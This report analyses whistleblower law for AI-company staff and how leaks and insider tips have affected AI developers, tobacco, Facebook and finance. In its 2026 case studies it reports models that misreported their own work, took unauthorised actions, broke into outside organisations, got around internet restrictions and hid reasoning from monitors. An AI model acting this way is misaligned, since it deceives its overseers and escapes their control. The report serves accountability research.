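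The Act might help a British employee who speaks to an embedded assessor. If she follows a procedure that her employer has authorised, the law treats her as having told the employer. An Anthropic employee could argue that the company authorised such a procedure by encouraging staff to talk to METR. OpenAI's staff would have a weaker argument because there are limits on whom Apollo may talk to.

### Trade secrets

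An employee who reveals trade secrets can also be sued by the developer and charged with a crime. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from both if they disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney. The disclosure must be solely for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law, as the Institute for Law & AI explains.

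A researcher might think that a new model design, like that of OpenAI's Astra, makes her company's monitoring useless. If she suspects that the company is ignoring its published safety framework, she has a suspected violation of SB 53 to report, because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The federal immunity then protects her from trade secret liability if she describes the design confidentially to California's Attorney General. If she thinks the design is catastrophically dangerous but legal, SB 53 still protects her job, but the federal immunity doesn't apply. If the company sued her, she could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but she would have to persuade a court. Congress could remove this mismatch by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger.

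The immunity never covers disclosures to journalists or outside assessors, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files. But it lets an employee show a lawyer evidence of a suspected violation before deciding what to do. The blog Astral Codex Ten recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice. That seems sensible, since legal protection depends heavily on who receives the information.

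### Acting with colleagues

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no recognised union. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten suggested that safety-conscious staff at AI companies could use this law if they would rather stay and fight than resign in protest. The post left open whether staying or resigning is better. Two employees acting together could be enough to qualify for protection, and they could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting interested employees.

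The paper argues that many safety issues are also workplace issues, including the staffing of safety teams, auditing requirements, whistleblower protections, and AI that builds better AI, which would replace the researchers. It concedes that the danger of AI destroying the world probably doesn't count as a workplace issue, because that would harm working conditions no more than everything else.

He puts more weight on bargaining power. Top researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, so a company would hesitate to fire dozens of them, even for a strike the law didn't protect. Employees at different companies could also coordinate. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a model that was harder to monitor before Anthropic did, staff at both companies could refuse to build it. He thinks agreements between employees attract less antitrust scrutiny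 than agreements between companies, but admits his example may be close to illegal.

The bargaining argument is persuasive for a large group of leading researchers, but much less so for the tester, whom the company could replace more easily. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows that a developer is willing to lose a few specialists. The legal argument is also limited because the Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so many senior researchers who manage teams would have no protection. An employer may also permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions, although it must offer them suitable vacancies later.

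Employees can be dismissed for criticising their employer publicly, even when they act as a group. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a dispute with their station, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. AI staff could lose protection for the same reason if they told the public that their company's model was unsafe without connecting this to their working conditions.

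The tester and two colleagues could reasonably claim protection if they asked managers to explain in writing whenever they leave a tester's result out of a safety report, because this concerns how they do their jobs. Their claim would be much weaker if they demanded that the company delay a launch for the public's sake. Acting as a group would not make it lawful to give a reporter confidential transcripts.

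### The tester's options

The table assumes that the tester works in the place named and has good enough grounds to believe there is a danger or breach that local law covers. The New York and Illinois rows describe the legal position from January 2027.

| Law | The board | A government agency | An outside assessor | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Probably protected | Protected; for a lawful danger, only at the Attorney General or a federal authority | Not protected | Not protected |
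| New York: section 740 | Probably protected | Protected, usually after notifying the employer | Not protected | Not protected |
| Illinois: SB 315 and the Whistleblower Act | Protected | Protected | Possibly, if she tells a supervisor there who informs her employer | Possibly, for a breach of SB 315; untested |
| EU Directive | Protected | Protected | Only if the company has made the assessor a reporting channel | After the authority fails to act, or in the exceptional cases |
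| UK Act | Protected | Protected if the recipient is a prescribed person for the subject | Possibly, if the employer has authorised it | Only under the stricter conditions |
| US trade secret immunity | Does not apply | Protected from trade secret claims over a suspected violation, but not from dismissal | Not protected | Not protected |
| US labour law | Only when acting with colleagues over working conditions | Same | Same | Same, and criticism of the product can forfeit protection |

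The answers in the assessor column are the least certain, which is a problem now that developers present embedded assessors as a main safeguard. In California, where it matters most, a company could encourage the tester to speak to METR and then dismiss her for what she said. She might argue that the dismissal violated public policy, a claim created by judges rather than by statute, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that even lawyers struggle to predict when such claims will succeed. California could extend SB 53's list to include any outside assessor to whom the developer has given access. Developers would lose very little, since the assessor must already keep the information confidential.

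Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill stops a developer from removing assessors after they report a danger. The EU Directive is a better model because it also covers people working for contractors.

SB 53 also excludes some serious harms because of how they happen. Gantt mentions chatbots that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes, which would probably not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a model that gives excellent instructions for terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. Such attacks could kill hundreds of people, but SB 53 doesn't list these explosives among its weapons. The law also excludes all lawful federal government activity, so an employee worried about a lawful military use of a model can't report it as a catastrophic risk.

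In each of these cases, a California employee has statutory protection only if they can identify a broken law. An employee in New York could instead argue that the danger was substantial and specific. California could adopt the same standard for reports to its Attorney General, who can already keep such reports out of public records.

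## What leaks from AI developers have changed

A tester who gives a journalist the results of her three runs loses most of her legal protection, so she would want to know what the story is likely to achieve. Wiblin thinks press exposure has achieved a remarkable amount at AI companies. OpenAI quickly backed down over its exit agreements in 2024, which supports his view, but that dispute was about employment terms. Leaks about product safety have had more mixed results.

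When people say that leaks bring accountability, they may mean that a company explains what it did or changes a policy, that someone responsible loses their position, or that a court or agency imposes a penalty. Any of these outcomes can be credited to a leak only if it would otherwise have happened much later or not at all.

### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reproduces the story, which does not identify who supplied the document. The rules permitted romantic conversations with children. They also let a chatbot write false claims about a living person, as long as it added that the claims were untrue. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy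 and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the passages on children erroneous. It had removed them earlier that month, after Reuters sent it questions but before Reuters published its report. Senator Edward J. Markey's office published a letter saying that Meta revised the rules only after the report made them public. The letter gets the order of events slightly wrong, but the senator was probably right that Meta acted because of Reuters. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to show the new version to anyone outside the company.

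The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of them resembled children. Meta did not change its rules after either story, which is good evidence that the leak itself led to the change. A company can describe a chatbot's bad behaviour as a fault or a lapse in enforcement, but the leaked document showed that Meta had approved it.

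The next day, Senator Josh Hawley told Mark Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records and hand over documents (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025), and Hawley's Senate subcommittee opened an investigation. According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, 44 state attorneys general wrote a joint letter urging stronger standards. By the end of August, Meta had announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or sexual subjects with teenagers. In September, after a hearing at which bereaved parents testified, Hawley also demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Zuckerberg declined to testify, and Meta turned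 over some of the material.

The leak deserves less credit for Meta's new protections for teenagers than for the passages Meta deleted. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that OpenAI added rules for teenagers at about the same time, although none of its rulebooks had leaked. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Meta faced similar public anger about chatbots and would probably have added some protections for teenagers within a few months even without the leak.

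The leak also didn't show who had made the decisions. Some of the answer came out in court filings in January 2026. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* quotes a March 2024 message in which an employee said that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, had asked in an email whether the company really wanted its products to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers.

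The filings came from a case New Mexico brought against Meta in December 2023, twenty months before the Reuters story. A jury found Meta liable under the state's consumer protection law, and a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice describes five years of court-ordered changes to the company's platforms. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, told Fortune (2026) that the changes include a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. The Reuters story may have helped him ask for the ban, but the lawsuit did not depend on the story.

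### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model deceived users more than its predecessor, sometimes by misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

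Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision within hours. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, had already spoken to the Journal on the record. In Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, she explains that OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to give up on hard tasks, and that the difficulty was balancing this persistence against the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions.

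An insider may have tipped off the Journal, or OpenAI may have given it the story. OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it told Axios first that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) has the word "exclusive" in its headline, but OpenAI had approved the disclosure.

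Whoever the source was, the report didn't cause the cancellation, because OpenAI had already decided on it. The report did prompt an explanation, but one would probably have come soon anyway, because OpenAI's developer conference opened the next day and people would have asked about a model they expected in October.

Still, the public learned something from the story that no rule required OpenAI to publish. OpenAI issued a *Safety overview* (2026) of its findings when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the new state laws also require public summaries when a model is released. There may therefore be no public record of a model that fails its tests and is never released, even if the company keeps using it internally. Leaks about such models are more valuable than leaks about released ones, and legislators could make them less necessary by requiring a short notice whenever a developer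 cancels a launch for safety reasons.

Politicians paid more attention to OpenAI's other troubles that month. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in October twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists. OpenAI had announced that pause before the Journal's story, after a different model got around its internet restrictions.

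### Two dozen insiders and no documents

The Axios story of 24 November 2026 had far more sources than either earlier report but contained no test results. The sources said that some internal models hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the story, describes debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep new models for internal use only and whether to continue training them at all. Some staff thought the problem was solvable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, employees also felt executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks".

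In August, Anthropic had already disclosed in one of its risk reports that it had a better, unreleased model called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Readers first learned in November how many staff were worried, and that some wanted training to stop.

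Both companies answered in general terms. Anthropic conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. This was a real concession to safety, but Anthropic had made it before the story appeared. The story did not describe a particular test, so neither company had to say whether a particular model had deceived its monitors in one. Meta could not answer so generally about its rulebook, because Reuters had a copy.

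The immediate consequences were mostly statements. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price, but this happened in premarket trading that Tuesday, and investors were also reacting to a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia, so the fall is poor evidence of the leak's effect.

That scandal also competed with other issues for politicians' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists technology inquiries that lawmakers say they plan. It has six entries dated from 24 November to 1 December. Four are about Nvidia, one about contractors for the Department of Homeland Security, and one about Google's dealings with schools. None is about the Axios story. Representative Greg Casar, who had demanded that Congress hear from the employees, is listed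 as a signatory of the letter about Google.

After a week, it is too early to call the story a failure. Democrats do not gain the power to issue subpoenas until 3 January 2027. If a committee then calls some of these employees to testify, the story will have achieved more than the cancelled launch did. If none has by the summer, it will be reasonable to conclude that the story changed little.

### How the 2026 security incidents became public

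Some of the most alarming safety news of 2026 did not come from leaks. OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates it to 11–13 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) gives the dates of those breaches, and Mint gives the dates of OpenAI's September incident.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay | First to disclose it |
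|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3 days after the attack ended | The victim |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI model in training gets around its internet restrictions | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days | OpenAI |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI could hardly have kept their role secret by then, because Hugging Face was investigating and had its own records.

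Anthropic's delay was much longer. Its disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, which suggests that another company's embarrassment led Anthropic to check its own tests, although it might have found the breaches anyway. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said that the Hugging Face attack had changed how AI companies thought about scaling safely. The article also mentions escapes from test environments that Meta reported, and 19 unauthorised actions that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, documented in its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

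OpenAI was much faster in September. Its monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, and the company told the public within five days. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed the same week that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

These disclosures created as much political pressure as the leaks did. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two letters with 51 signatures that asked the companies for explanations and called for hearings. House Democrats also gave OpenAI until 24 August to answer 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). But Democrats were then in the minority and couldn't make the chief executives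 testify without the Republican Speaker's help. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack followed in November. So a regulator can start a case without a leak if somebody outside the company notices the harm or the company admits it.

The safety tester's case is different because no outsider was harmed, so there is no victim to announce it. Outsiders will learn of the three runs only through an insider or an assessor with access to the database. The incidents of 2026 mostly show that the public can find out about a failure once it reaches someone else's computers, so they are weak evidence that leaks are unnecessary.

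### Two leaks with known endings

The AI cases are too recent for anyone to know their full effects. Two older leaks, from a cigarette maker and a social media company, give a better idea of how long a leak's effects take to appear.

In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Three weeks later The New York Times reported on internal papers from one of the seven, Brown & Williamson. The company's general counsel had written in 1963 that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied thousands of pages. An anonymous sender also mailed about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson sued to get them back and lost, and the university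 put them online in 1995.

Later in May 1994, Mississippi became the first state to sue the tobacco industry. Its lawyers had been planning the case since 1993, but the papers gave them proof of what the industry had known and showed them what else to ask for. The states then obtained tens of millions of pages through the courts. In November 1998, the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. Federal prosecutors investigated whether the executives had lied to Congress but never charged them with perjury.

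Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal research before she left in 2021. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. The Journal began publishing its stories on 13 September. According to one slide, Facebook's Instagram app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the Journal had misrepresented the research, but two weeks after the first story it paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children. It had continued with those plans after 44 attorneys general asked it to drop them in May. As with Meta's chatbot rules, the company changed course only after its documents became public.

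A group of states announced an investigation of Instagram that November and sued in October 2023. They alleged that the company, by then called Meta, knew its apps were addictive for children and hid it. They settled in August 2026, nearly five years after the leak, on terms described in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denies the allegations but will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, limit by default how long teenagers can use its apps, and accept an independent auditor who can talk to the attorneys general. Unlike METR at Anthropic or Apollo at OpenAI, this auditor will not be there at the company's invitation. The deal still needed court approval when the California Attorney General's office published *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

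Haugen was only partly responsible for this. State officials were already worried about Instagram, and parents and school districts brought their own lawsuits. But the research helped turn a general worry about social media into an allegation that one company had concealed what it knew. Without it, the states might still have sued, but probably later and with a weaker case.

### Which consequences followed

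| Leak | Explanation | Change of policy | Loss of position | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson papers, 1994 | Little; the company fought to recover the papers | Advertising limits, in 1998 | None clearly due to the leak | About $206 billion from the industry, after 4½ years |
| Facebook research, 2021 | Yes, though the company disputed the reporting | Paused its Instagram for children within two weeks | None known | Up to $17 billion, after almost 5 years |
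| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Yes, immediately | Deleted passages before publication; more changes within weeks | None known | None clearly due to the leak; New Mexico won a ban in an earlier lawsuit |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, the same day | None; OpenAI had already decided | None known | None |
| Insiders' account in Axios, November 2026 | General statements only | None by 1 December | None known | None by 1 December |

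Explanations are the easiest response to get from a company after a leak, because the company gives up little by explaining and looks guilty if it stays silent about a genuine document. But explanations are worth much less when outsiders can't check them, as with Meta's revised rules.

Policy changes came quickly when the press had a document and the company could fix the problem with little disruption to its business. Deleting a few paragraphs from a rulebook doesn't delay any product. Pausing an unfinished product for children is more disruptive, but Facebook could survive without it. No leak in the table made an AI developer withdraw or delay a major model. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra despite the disruption, but because of its own tests. There is therefore almost no evidence that leaks can stop a dangerous launch, which is what many safety staff would most want a leak to do.

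No senior executive clearly lost a job over what any of these leaks revealed, and Zuckerberg has remained in charge of Meta throughout. The people who lost their jobs at AI developers were suspected sources, such as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed after the September 2026 story about Astra's design.

Both large penalties took years and relied on more than the leak. States had lawyers, the power to demand records, and laws against deceiving consumers. They could also point to people whom cigarettes or apps had already harmed. Leaks about AI safety often concern a disaster that hasn't happened, so there may be nobody to compensate. A leaked record would be most useful to a court if it contradicted something the company had told the public. A story saying only that staff are frightened wouldn't do that, but the tester's transcripts might, because the safety report presents the monitor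 as a safeguard.

### Leaks that nobody remembers

All five cases are famous, which makes leaks look more effective than they are. People remember the tobacco papers because the industry eventually paid billions. If nothing had come of the papers, few people would now know of Merrell Williams, who leaked them.

Suppose insiders give journalists 40 safety stories in a year, and 4 of them change something. Five years later, people writing about leaks remember all 4 successes and perhaps 4 of the 36 failures. Half of the leaks they remember worked, although the success rate for all 40 was one in ten.

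A CNBC report from May 2025, carried by NBC Los Angeles as *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, may have been forgotten, and it's hard to name anything that changed because of it. It draws on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them unnamed because they had no permission to speak. They said companies were taking shortcuts in safety testing to get products out faster, much as insiders told Axios a year and a half later. The article's most concrete example came from OpenAI, which had admitted in a blog post that it was wrong to release a model after expert testers said its behaviour felt "off".

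Some successes go unnoticed too. If Meta had deleted its rules and Reuters had then dropped the story, the leak would have worked and nobody outside Meta and Reuters would have known. A manager may also correct a safety report because she fears someone will leak the original. Nobody can count these cases, and they could be common.

The missing failures are probably the bigger problem, since a newspaper that has obtained a good document rarely drops the story just because the company has fixed the fault. This is a guess, but a group such as AIWI could gather evidence fairly easily. It could list each press story that relies on inside information from an AI developer on the day the story appears, before the outcome is known. It could note whether the reporter had documents and what the insiders wanted, then check after six months, two years and five years what the company and the authorities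 had done. The five-year check matters most for penalties, since the states had not yet filed their lawsuit two years after Haugen's documents came out.

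## Whether insider reports lead to more enforcement

No one has yet compiled a list of leaks from AI developers that would show how often they achieve nothing. Finance has much better records, and researchers have compared government cases there that involved a whistleblower with cases that didn't. Most of these whistleblowers went to officials rather than reporters, so their experience is a useful guide to what might happen if a safety tester at an AI developer wrote to a regulator.

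### How the SEC pays for information

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), to get an award a person must voluntarily give the agency original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. "Voluntarily" means before officials ask about the subject. "Original" means the information comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis, so forwarding a newspaper story wouldn't count.

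The SEC awards whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money collected. For awards of up to $5 million, it normally starts from the full 30%. For larger awards, it pays more to people who supply important evidence or help investigators understand it, and less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it.

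Employees don't have to report internally first, but doing so can increase the award. This seems a sensible compromise, because it gives staff who trust their company a reason to tell it early and lets others go straight to the agency.

The law forbids the SEC to reveal details that could identify a whistleblower, with some exceptions, such as when a defendant has a right to see the evidence. A whistleblower can also hide her name from the SEC by using a lawyer. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Emergency Deadline (June 1, 2026)*, she signs the official form, and the lawyer keeps it and files a copy without her identifying details. This wouldn't fully protect the tester, since so few people could have read her write-up. She would also need advice before copying anything, since the SEC pays nothing to people who broke criminal law to get their evidence, as *The SEC's Whistleblower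 Program* explains.

The latest figures, for the year to 30 September 2026, come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The award figures for 2024 come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

| Fiscal year | Tips | Total awards | People who received awards | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 25,000 | Over $255 million | 47 | 583 |
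| 2025 | About 27,000 | Over $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Over $158 million | 65 | 348 |

The number of people who come forward is much smaller than the tip totals suggest. The same two people sent over 14,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. In 2026, one award was made for every 400 tips. This ratio is not a success rate, because most awards are for tips from earlier years and a useful tip earns nothing if the penalties stay below $1 million.

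The SEC's enforcement actions fell by 40% in two years while the number of tips barely changed. Legal 500 attributes the fall to a new approach of "quality over quantity" under the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins. Steady tips therefore do not guarantee steady enforcement, because the agency's leaders decide how many cases to bring. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that the agency has also become stingier with awards. The average award was about $2.4 million in 2026, less than half the 2024 average, although a few very large awards can distort the average.

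### The rule against gag clauses

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Troutman's *Navigating the SEC's Whistleblower Enforcement Wave*, a discussion among lawyers, counts more than 20 cases under the rule since 2015.

In the first case, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC penalized the wording itself, though it knew of nobody the statement had silenced. This approach suits gag clauses, which can deter reports even when they are unenforceable.

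The fines vary widely. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. A few months earlier, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. The Monolith case matters for AI because it confirms that the rule covers privately held companies, and OpenAI was privately held when its exit agreements became news.

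### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked weak, and identified who first revealed each of the remaining 216 frauds.

No single group dominated. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues credit employees with exposing 19% of the frauds, industry regulators with 16%, and auditors and the media with 14% each. The SEC, the agency responsible for policing these frauds, found only 6%, about a third as many as employees did.

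The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered. The study understates employees' importance if they are good at finding small frauds that never reach court. The 19% figure overstates how willing employees are to speak if the best-hidden frauds are the ones they know about and never mention. Dyck and colleagues cannot correct for this, because nobody has a list of undiscovered frauds.

The draft also compares health care with other industries. Health care employees who report fraud can often claim a share of what the government recovers, because much of the fraud involves public money. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so money may not explain the whole gap. The draft also found no increase in frivolous lawsuits where rewards were available,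 which is some reassurance that rewards don't mostly attract baseless complaints.

### Penalties and speed

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) asked what happens to a case when a whistleblower is involved. They collected the cases the SEC and the Justice Department had brought over false financial reporting since 2002. They identified whistleblowers from two sources, one of which was a set of 934 complaints from employees who said their companies had punished them for reporting financial misconduct.

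Whistleblowers were involved in 22.5% of the 658 cases, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Their involvement made financial penalties for the company 8.5% more likely and criminal penalties for employees 6.6% more likely. The differences in the size of the penalties were much larger.

| Predicted average, where there was a penalty of this kind | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
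|---|---|---|
| Penalties for the company | $8.7 million | $30.7 million |
| Penalties for employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

Call and colleagues advise caution about these averages because a few enormous penalties heavily affect them. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), covered 1,133 cases going back to 1978 and estimated that a whistleblower added about $77 million to a company's penalties, compared with the $22 million difference in the table. Both versions found higher penalties, but it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

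Cases that began with a whistleblower's tip also reached the authorities sooner. When a whistleblower joined an investigation already under way, the proceedings tended to last longer, perhaps because officials had more evidence to go through. A tester worried about a launch would care more about how soon an investigation starts than how quickly it ends.

Employees may be more willing to risk their jobs over a huge fraud than over a small one, and a huge fraud would bring higher penalties anyway. Call and colleagues therefore adjusted for factors such as the length of the violation, the number of senior executives involved and how far the share price fell when the news came out. In the earlier version of the paper, they also reweighted the cases so that those with and without whistleblowers were similar on these measures, and the estimated effect got slightly bigger. These methods are about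 as much as such data allow, but they can't remove differences that nobody measured. For example, an email that proves a fraud was deliberate may encourage an employee to come forward and also lead to a longer sentence.

The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that every case in the study ended in enforcement. If 1,000 employees write to the SEC and 30 of their letters lead to cases, the study includes those 30 and omits the other 970. Call and colleagues mention Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst who told the SEC five times, starting in May 2000, that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. The agency didn't act until the scheme collapsed in 2008. So the study provides fairly good evidence that insiders strengthen the cases officials bring, but very little about how often a report leads them to bring one.

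### What happens when rewards increase

A better test would change the incentive to report without changing the companies. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes close to such a test by studying the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. The Justice Department investigates each lawsuit and decides whether to take it over.

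Over the years, several appeals courts issued rulings that raised what whistleblowers could expect to gain. Each ruling binds only the court's own part of the country, so the researchers could compare places where the incentives had grown with places where they had not. According to Waters Kraus' *Do Cash-for-Whistleblower Programs Really Work?*, the study covered more than 5,000 lawsuits.

Higher rewards led to more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated them for longer, took over a larger percentage and settled a larger percentage. If the extra money had mainly attracted bad claims, those percentages should have fallen. The rise in takeovers is more convincing evidence than the rise in settlements, because companies sometimes settle weak claims to save legal costs, but the government has little reason to take over a weak one.

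This is the strongest evidence that insider reports cause enforcement. Whistleblowers did not choose when the courts would rule, so the results are much less likely to reflect only the seriousness of their cases. Something else could have changed in the same regions at the same time, but this would have to have happened repeatedly. The result doesn't mean that most reports succeed, and in a 2019 version by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, only 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement.

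The expected reward is also fairly modest. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos estimate in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that whistleblowers under the Act can expect about $140,000. That is roughly three months' pay for the tester in the earlier illustration, who earns $550,000 a year.

Rewards may also prevent fraud, which enforcement figures don't capture. Chicago Booth describes a study by Lee, which found that the threat of whistleblowing under state false claims laws cut the probability of accounting fraud at a company by 7%. The SEC's programme had a similar effect. If companies behave better because they expect reports, the number of cases may fall even though the programme is working, so AI regulators shouldn't judge a reporting channel only by how many fines it produces.

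### An engineer's evidence about Hyundai

Reports of financial fraud are mostly about numbers in accounts, whereas AI safety staff report how a machine behaves. A closer comparison is the case of Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai. In 2016 he told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety agency, that Hyundai was failing to deal properly with a fault in its Theta II engines, which could seize up or catch fire. Hyundai dismissed him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets.

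NHTSA opened a formal investigation in 2017. In November 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of up to $210 million for recalling 1.6 million vehicles too slowly and giving the agency inaccurate information. They paid $81 million in cash, had to spend part of the rest on safety, and would owe the remainder only if they broke the agreement.

A year later NHTSA gave Kim more than $24 million, the first award under a 2015 law that copies the SEC's range of 10 to 30%. He received the maximum, more than five years after his report.

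Kim's case shows that officials can use technical evidence from insiders, though one success can't establish how often engineers' reports work, and Hyundai had already recalled some of the cars before he contacted NHTSA. The agency had engineers who could assess what he told them and a clear rule to enforce. Carmakers must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, so the agency only had to show that the companies had known about the defect and waited, not that a particular engine would have killed anyone.

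### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The best-known insider report to a federal agency about an AI developer also concerned a clear rule. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards, required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and barred criticism with no exception for statements to the SEC. Any of these terms could violate the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every such agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell its staff about their rights.

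OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. That change followed the Vox story. The SEC can still punish a company for agreements it has abandoned, and it usually has five years to seek civil penalties, which gives it until 2029 for agreements that OpenAI used in 2024. No case against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public, but the SEC rarely confirms investigations, so the lack of a public case doesn't mean that it ignored the complaint.

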